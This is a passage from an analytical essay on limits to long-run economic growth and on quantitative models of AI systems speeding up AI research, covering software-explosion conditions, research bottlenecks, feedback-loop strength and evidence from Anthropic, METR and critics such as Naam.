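The economy would then need to fit several copies of today's world economy into every atom in the galaxy. It couldn't spread beyond the galaxy within 8,200 years without travelling faster than light.

The exact number of atoms hardly matters. A million times as many would add only 700 years. The growth rate matters much more:

| Growth | Years until output is 3 × 10^70 times today's |
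| --- | --- |
| 1% a year | 16,300 |
| 2% a year | 8,200 |
| doubling every 15 years | 3,500 |
| doubling every year | 234 |
| doubling every month | 20 |

If atoms do limit growth, modern growth is a brief episode in the roughly 200,000-year history of our species. Karnofsky concludes that this is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. People who consider growth of a few percent a year normal are generalising from about two centuries.

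None of this implies that an explosion is coming. If the growth rate starts at 2% and halves every century, for example, output levels off at less than twenty times its present size. Karnofsky lists stagnation, explosion and collapse as three possible futures, and the calculation is equally compatible with all of them. His argument that an explosion would be "right on trend" relies on Roodman's curve and shares its difficulties.

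The calculation doesn't fix a date for the end of growth either. Karnofsky acknowledges in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that a common reaction was to ask him to call back in a few thousand years. The calculation also concerns percentage growth, so it doesn't show that progress is near its fastest in the FAQ's sense. An economy a thousand times the size of today's that grew by only 0.1% a year would still add fifty times as much each year as today's does at 2%.

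Hanson saw no conflict between distant limits to growth and faster growth sooner. Econlib (2009) called it strange that he had turned pessimistic about the long run, since he had also speculated that the economy might start doubling every few days within decades. The two claims are compatible because an economy that doubled every three days would complete all 234 doublings in less than two years.

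### Value without more matter

The best reply to Hanson and Karnofsky is that economic output consists of value, not atoms. A better song uses no more matter than a worse one. Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), a response to Hanson, describes a universe with just one person and a very good virtual reality machine, in which that person lives as a god. If such a life can keep getting better, the number of atoms doesn't limit its value.

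In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky accepts that this is conceivable and tries to show what it would take. He imagines that the best single second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then imagines a "perfect year" made up of such seconds, and a galaxy in which every atom is a person having one. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that level in about 9,150 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this changes the answer by only about 120 years.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be 20 billion times better than the "perfect year".

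This makes endless growth look absurd, but doesn't prove it impossible. A commenter in the forum discussion of *This Can't Go On* observes that people's intuitions about economies inside atoms don't establish where the physical limits are. Matter can be arranged in vastly more ways than there are atoms. If value could somehow double with every extra bit of storage, the Bekenstein bound would allow about 10^43 doublings for one kilogram within a radius of one metre, compared with the 234 in Karnofsky's calculation.

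But nobody has given a reason why value should rise that way. Adding one book to a library greatly increases the number of possible contents, but readers don't find the library twice as good. Karnofsky's positive argument seems stronger. Anyone who understood how to arrange matter to create such enormous value would probably do it quickly and get close to the best possible arrangement. Steady 2% growth for ten thousand years would require improvements of the same proportional size every year.

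His argument also depends on growth meaning real gains in everything that people value, which excludes growth that is partly an artefact of the statistics. Statisticians build long-run output figures by comparing one year with the next, so the figures could in principle rise by 2% a year for millennia without anyone at the end being 10^70 times better off. The number of atoms would then not limit the published growth rate, but that rate would no longer be a good measure of progress.

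## Models of AI doing AI research

Roodman thought AI was most likely to restart the long acceleration, because machines that do research would again turn extra output into extra inventors. Economists and forecasters have since studied a smaller version of that loop, in which AI systems improve the software they run on. Whether progress keeps accelerating or levels off in this version depends on a few numbers, which researchers try to estimate mostly from AI companies' records.

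### The condition for a software explosion

In 2025 Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, asked what would happen if AI took over all the work of improving AI software while the stock of chips stayed the same. They used "software" to mean the algorithms and data behind an AI system. Software that is twice as efficient needs half as much computing power for the same performance, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

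The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the total effort more than doubles efficiency, so the larger AI workforce finishes the next doubling sooner than the last. Davidson's group calls this a *software intelligence explosion*. If r is below 1, percentage growth slows even though AI does all the research.

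In terms of the growth equation X' = gX^φ, the exponent is φ = 2 − 1/r, provided that researchers working in parallel don't get in each other's way. If the first doubling takes a month:

| r | φ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 2.8 times as long | about 1,500 years |
| 1 | 1 | equally long | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 11% shorter | 6.3 months |
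| 3.6 | 1.72 | 39% shorter | 2.5 months |

Davidson and his co-author Thomas Houlden put r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Their best guess is barely high enough for an explosion, and the range covers outcomes from near-stagnation to a thousandfold gain in eleven weeks. They based the estimate on past software progress and lowered it to account for limited computing power. In the past, AI companies added chips as they added researchers. If the number of chips is fixed, each additional researcher has less computing power for experiments and so contributes less.

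Davidson and Houlden made two further guesses that determine how big the explosion would be. They assumed that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with 8 in the middle, and that software efficiency would have a ceiling between a million and ten quadrillion times its level when automation begins. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. These figures measure progress at the recent overall pace, which includes the contribution of new chips. They acknowledged that guesswork strongly influenced the results.

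### A run that peaks

In their model, r falls as software approaches the ceiling, so an explosion speeds up, peaks and dies away. The run below uses invented figures within their ranges. Before automation, software efficiency triples every year, so a tenfold gain takes 25 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tripling rate for recent progress. Automation makes progress eight times as fast, so the first tenfold gain takes 3.1 months. r starts at 1.6 and falls by 0.2 with each tenfold gain, reaching zero at a ceiling of 100 million times the starting efficiency.

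| Software efficiency | Time taken | Average gain per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 | 3.1 months | 2.9 |
| 10 to 100 | 1.6 months | 55 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1.1 months | 810 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1.1 months | 8,100 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 2 months | 46,000 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 9.1 months | 98,000 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 24 years | 31,000 |

Percentage growth peaks at an efficiency of about 1,000, where r falls below 1. The absolute rate of progress keeps rising until r falls to ½, at an efficiency of roughly 300,000. By then a tenfold gain takes about three times as long as it did when automation began. People working in AI might well think the explosion had ended before the Extropian FAQ's singularity arrived.

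The first nine months bring a 100,000-fold gain. At recent rates, software and additional chips together multiply the effective computing power behind the best systems by about 13 a year, so this gain equals about four and a half years of ordinary progress. It would count towards Davidson and Houlden's 60%, but not their 20%.

### The slowest part of research

In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automation by AI could lead to explosive growth, and why it might not. When production needs several things that can't replace one another, the one that improves most slowly eventually determines how fast output grows. Farmers, for example, became enormously more productive, but food became cheap and farming shrank to a small share of the economy, so further gains there now add little to total growth.

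The same could happen inside an AI company. Suppose half the time on a research project goes into thinking and half into running experiments. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project runs about 1.8 times as fast, and even a thousandfold speedup in thinking makes the project only about twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues show how this could turn an explosion into a temporary "growth spurt", similar to the surges Ramez Naam described on the extropians' list in 1997. Suppose that training a system involves two processes, each using 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process four times as efficient cuts the total from 100 to 62.5. Making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total to just over 50, and the spurt ends because almost no further reduction is possible. Some components also have little room to improve. If the low-level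 code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, it can improve at most twofold.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discussed the bottleneck argument in a 2023 review of whether AI could cause explosive growth across the whole economy. They considered nine counterarguments to explosive growth and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. But they left open whether physical bottlenecks in production could prevent it, and thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

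Davidson's group has a good reply for the case of software. Better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need, so a fixed stock of chips can support more experiments as software improves. In the example of the research project, both halves would speed up, and the project would no longer be limited to twice its original pace.

The reply works only if the smaller experiments are informative. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithmic progress made small training runs about 1.5 times as efficient each year and the largest runs 2.5 times as efficient. If the best ideas work only at large scale, researchers can't find or use them by running many small experiments.

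An extreme version, in an appendix to the same paper, has AI capability depend on algorithms A and training compute T (the computing power used to train a system) as

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100. Capability then stops at 10,000, however clever the researchers become. But the authors also suggest a less gloomy reading of Gundlach's result. Developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were expecting ever more chips. If the supply stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

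Direct evidence on how well thinking can replace experiments is poor. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, had tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, but their results were inconclusive. The most informative test would be to give teams randomly chosen amounts of both, but this would be expensive.

### The 15% threshold

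Davidson's group studied a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI is already strong enough to produce what they call *self-sustaining acceleration* while people still do much of the work. The term means that growth in AI capabilities would keep speeding up even if no more people or chips were added.

They multiply three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

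1. the return to research, which corresponds to Davidson's r;
2. how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when its software improves.

Davidson's group could in effect set the product of the last two numbers to 1, because under full automation, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. If automation is only partial, the two numbers have to be measured.

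Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research resources had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself if those points are enough to double research effort again, which means each point must raise research effort by roughly 15%.

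The second number is the least certain. It is a rough estimate based on two versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI system, which were released more than a year apart and differed by 16 points. At the start of that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineering work at all. By the end, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. The paper concluded that feedback was "not currently strong enough", though it seemed to be getting stronger.

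That conclusion depends on which estimates go into the calculation. The table shows the strength of the loop for some of the others that they cite, keeping the growth of research resources the same:

| AI makes researchers faster by | Software efficiency triples each year | Software efficiency rises tenfold each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

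The speed-ups of 1.4 and 2 come from a survey of technical workers by METR, which tests AI systems. The tripling is a 2024 estimate of progress in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate for training as a whole. With that figure and the fourfold speed-up, the loop is already strong enough.

There are reasons to doubt that combination. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, and making people faster raises total research effort by less than the speedup, because research also needs computing power. Research resources may also have grown much faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. The authors take this as a sign that AI has become more valuable in research. But it also means the company is putting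 far more resources into research, so each unit yields less progress unless progress has sped up to match.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If nearly all the fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the figure for those points is about 19%, above the threshold. In a separate note, METR (2026), two of the authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

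More capable AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the software loop, so loops that are too weak separately can be strong enough together. A software loop of 0.56 would need only another 0.44 to reach 1. The economic loops are slower, though, because they depend on building data centres. Local opposition in the United States helped stop at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Political opposition might therefore cause progress to peak long before physical limits do.

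The choice of index can also shift the date of fastest progress by months. The index used here rises by about 15 points for every tenfold gain in software efficiency, so its speed follows the *percentage* growth of software efficiency. In the seven-row run above, it would rise fastest at an efficiency of about 1,000, by 13.5 points a month. In the sixth row, where software efficiency gains the most per month in absolute terms, it would rise by only 1.6 points a month, or about 20 a year. Ordinary growth in software and chips, at the rates above, would give 17 a year.

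### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, argues that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that evidence from inside the companies is needed. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the essay, the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day had risen about eightfold since 2024. The company had also compared Claude with its researchers at making research decisions. Versions released in 2025 did better than the researchers in 50% of cases, and a version tested in April 2026 did better in 64%.

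Lines of code are a poor measure of progress because a program can be longer without being better. Critics often say AI lacks research judgement, so the comparison of decisions is more interesting. But winning 64% of comparisons doesn't show how much those decisions mattered or how much they sped up research.

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at that level in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, which includes work where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the measured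 work had reached AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic made the index. The company drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the result could be too high, though the same bias in both months could not easily explain a rise from 1% to 26%.

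Even an accurate index would measure the share of work, and a large share doesn't necessarily mean a large increase in speed. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, all the work would be finished only 1.35 times as fast. The remaining work also includes supervising Claude. According to The Decoder's report on the June essay, human code review had already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. For the loop to become much stronger, AI would have to take over more of the checking too.

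The essay also described three futures. In one, the exponential curves turn out to be S-curves, or shortages of energy and chips slow progress. Anthropic thought this unlikely because the curves had not yet begun to flatten, but an S-curve doesn't flatten in its early part either.

### A doubling of pace

Later in the autumn, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), METR found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic itself had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released the model Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier.

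METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace exactly doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before.

METR's work is the most direct evidence so far that AI speeds up AI progress, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR relied on unpublished data and Anthropic's internal measure of capability, and the acceleration is much clearer when the data include models that Anthropic hasn't released. The published version leaves out some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. METR reported no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but readers can't verify this because Anthropic removed the analysis of possible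 bottlenecks.

A doubling doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. Suppose that new staff and chips would by themselves raise capabilities by 10 points a year, and the loop has a strength of 0.5. The first 10 points improve research enough to add 5 more, which add another 2.5, and so on:

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20 points a year

A loop of strength L below 1 eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − L), so a strength of 0.5 doubles it. METR's range of speed-ups, from 1.3 to 3 times, corresponds to strengths between about 0.23 and 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure of 0.56 would give a speed-up of about 2.3 times. Their finding that the loop is too weak to sustain itself is therefore compatible with METR's finding that the pace of progress has doubled.

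A loop stronger than 1 would also double the pace of progress at some point on its way to a much larger increase. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar idea, a "reproduction number" like that of an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. Above 1, the effect of each improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next, and below 1 it shrinks. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid while it is still below 1, so a single measurement of the pace can't show whether the number is above 1. A series of measurements would be better because, with steady growth in staff and chips, a weak loop's effect on the pace should level off, while a self-sustaining loop should keep speeding progress up.

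In a forecasting study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR's doubling, if accurate, is a large step towards that. But a loop of strength 0.67 would triple the growth rate without an intelligence explosion.

### Naam's case against an explosion

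Naam, by then a writer on energy and technology, returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2. The lowest speed-up in the table of loop strengths, 1.4 times, gives a strength of 0.14 if software efficiency triples each year, so his estimate is not an extreme reading of the evidence. He still expected very rapid progress, and noted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

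Noahpinion summarises his main arguments. OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short stretches of research. Because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability would speed up research less than the one before, and faster progress would require exponentially more money and computing power. Finally, there was no sign yet that AI progress had accelerated.

METR's report has weakened the last argument. By the simple multiplier above, a loop of 0.1 to 0.2 would speed up progress by only 11% to 25%, and METR's range starts at 30%. Either the loop at Anthropic is stronger than Naam thought, the company's internal measure exaggerates the acceleration, or AI caused less of it than METR guessed. Public evidence doesn't show which is true, but the first explanation seems the most straightforward.

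The argument about short stretches of research has held up better. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts with newer figures on AI's work inside OpenAI. The forecasts covered the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long a person would need. For real research tasks at OpenAI, that length grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected from tests. Real work is messier than tests that a computer can mark, and Naam thinks the forecasters mistook progress on tests for progress on real work.

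His figures and METR's don't directly conflict, because they come from different companies and measure different things. AI could improve faster on a capability index while the length of the real tasks it can complete alone grows slowly. Research can also speed up considerably if AI does many short tasks and people combine the results, though people's time would eventually limit the speedup.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubted that an explosion was coming. In Noahpinion's account, they accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with Hanson's easiest-first objection from 1998, rising difficulty prevents an explosion only if it keeps pace with or outpaces the researchers' ability. Rising costs do show that money has helped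 drive the acceleration, so the loop is less likely to be able to continue without more money.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, expects AI to improve at research as it has at mathematics. In a few years it went from failing at simple sums to solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. He thinks the same strengths suit AI research, which also has many easy gains for anyone persistent enough to look for them.

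The comparison is better for some parts of AI research than for others. A computer can check a formal proof or quickly measure whether new code runs faster, but testing a new design for a large system may take an expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking is cheap, so they think "narrow" capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than "broad" ones. Software efficiency could then rise rapidly with little effect on the economy. They also cite evidence that AI's independent work on algorithms quickly runs into diminishing returns, as one would expect if persistence mainly yields the easy gains.

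If narrow capabilities did advance much faster than general ones, research software, mathematics and economic output would each have their own time of fastest progress. The gaps between these times might be long, as in the "social shear" that Finney imagined in 1998. An advance in one area could also spread to others. For instance, a system optimizing only for its test score might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every area.

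AI companies have begun to propose public measures of their own pace. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that in late November 2026 OpenAI published the record of its models' *perplexity* after pretraining and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. Comparable figures from several companies would be useful, since so much of the evidence now comes from Anthropic. But perplexity has a floor, because nobody can always predict a writer's next word. Progress on this measure must eventually slow, and it could slow while AI was still getting better at research faster than ever.
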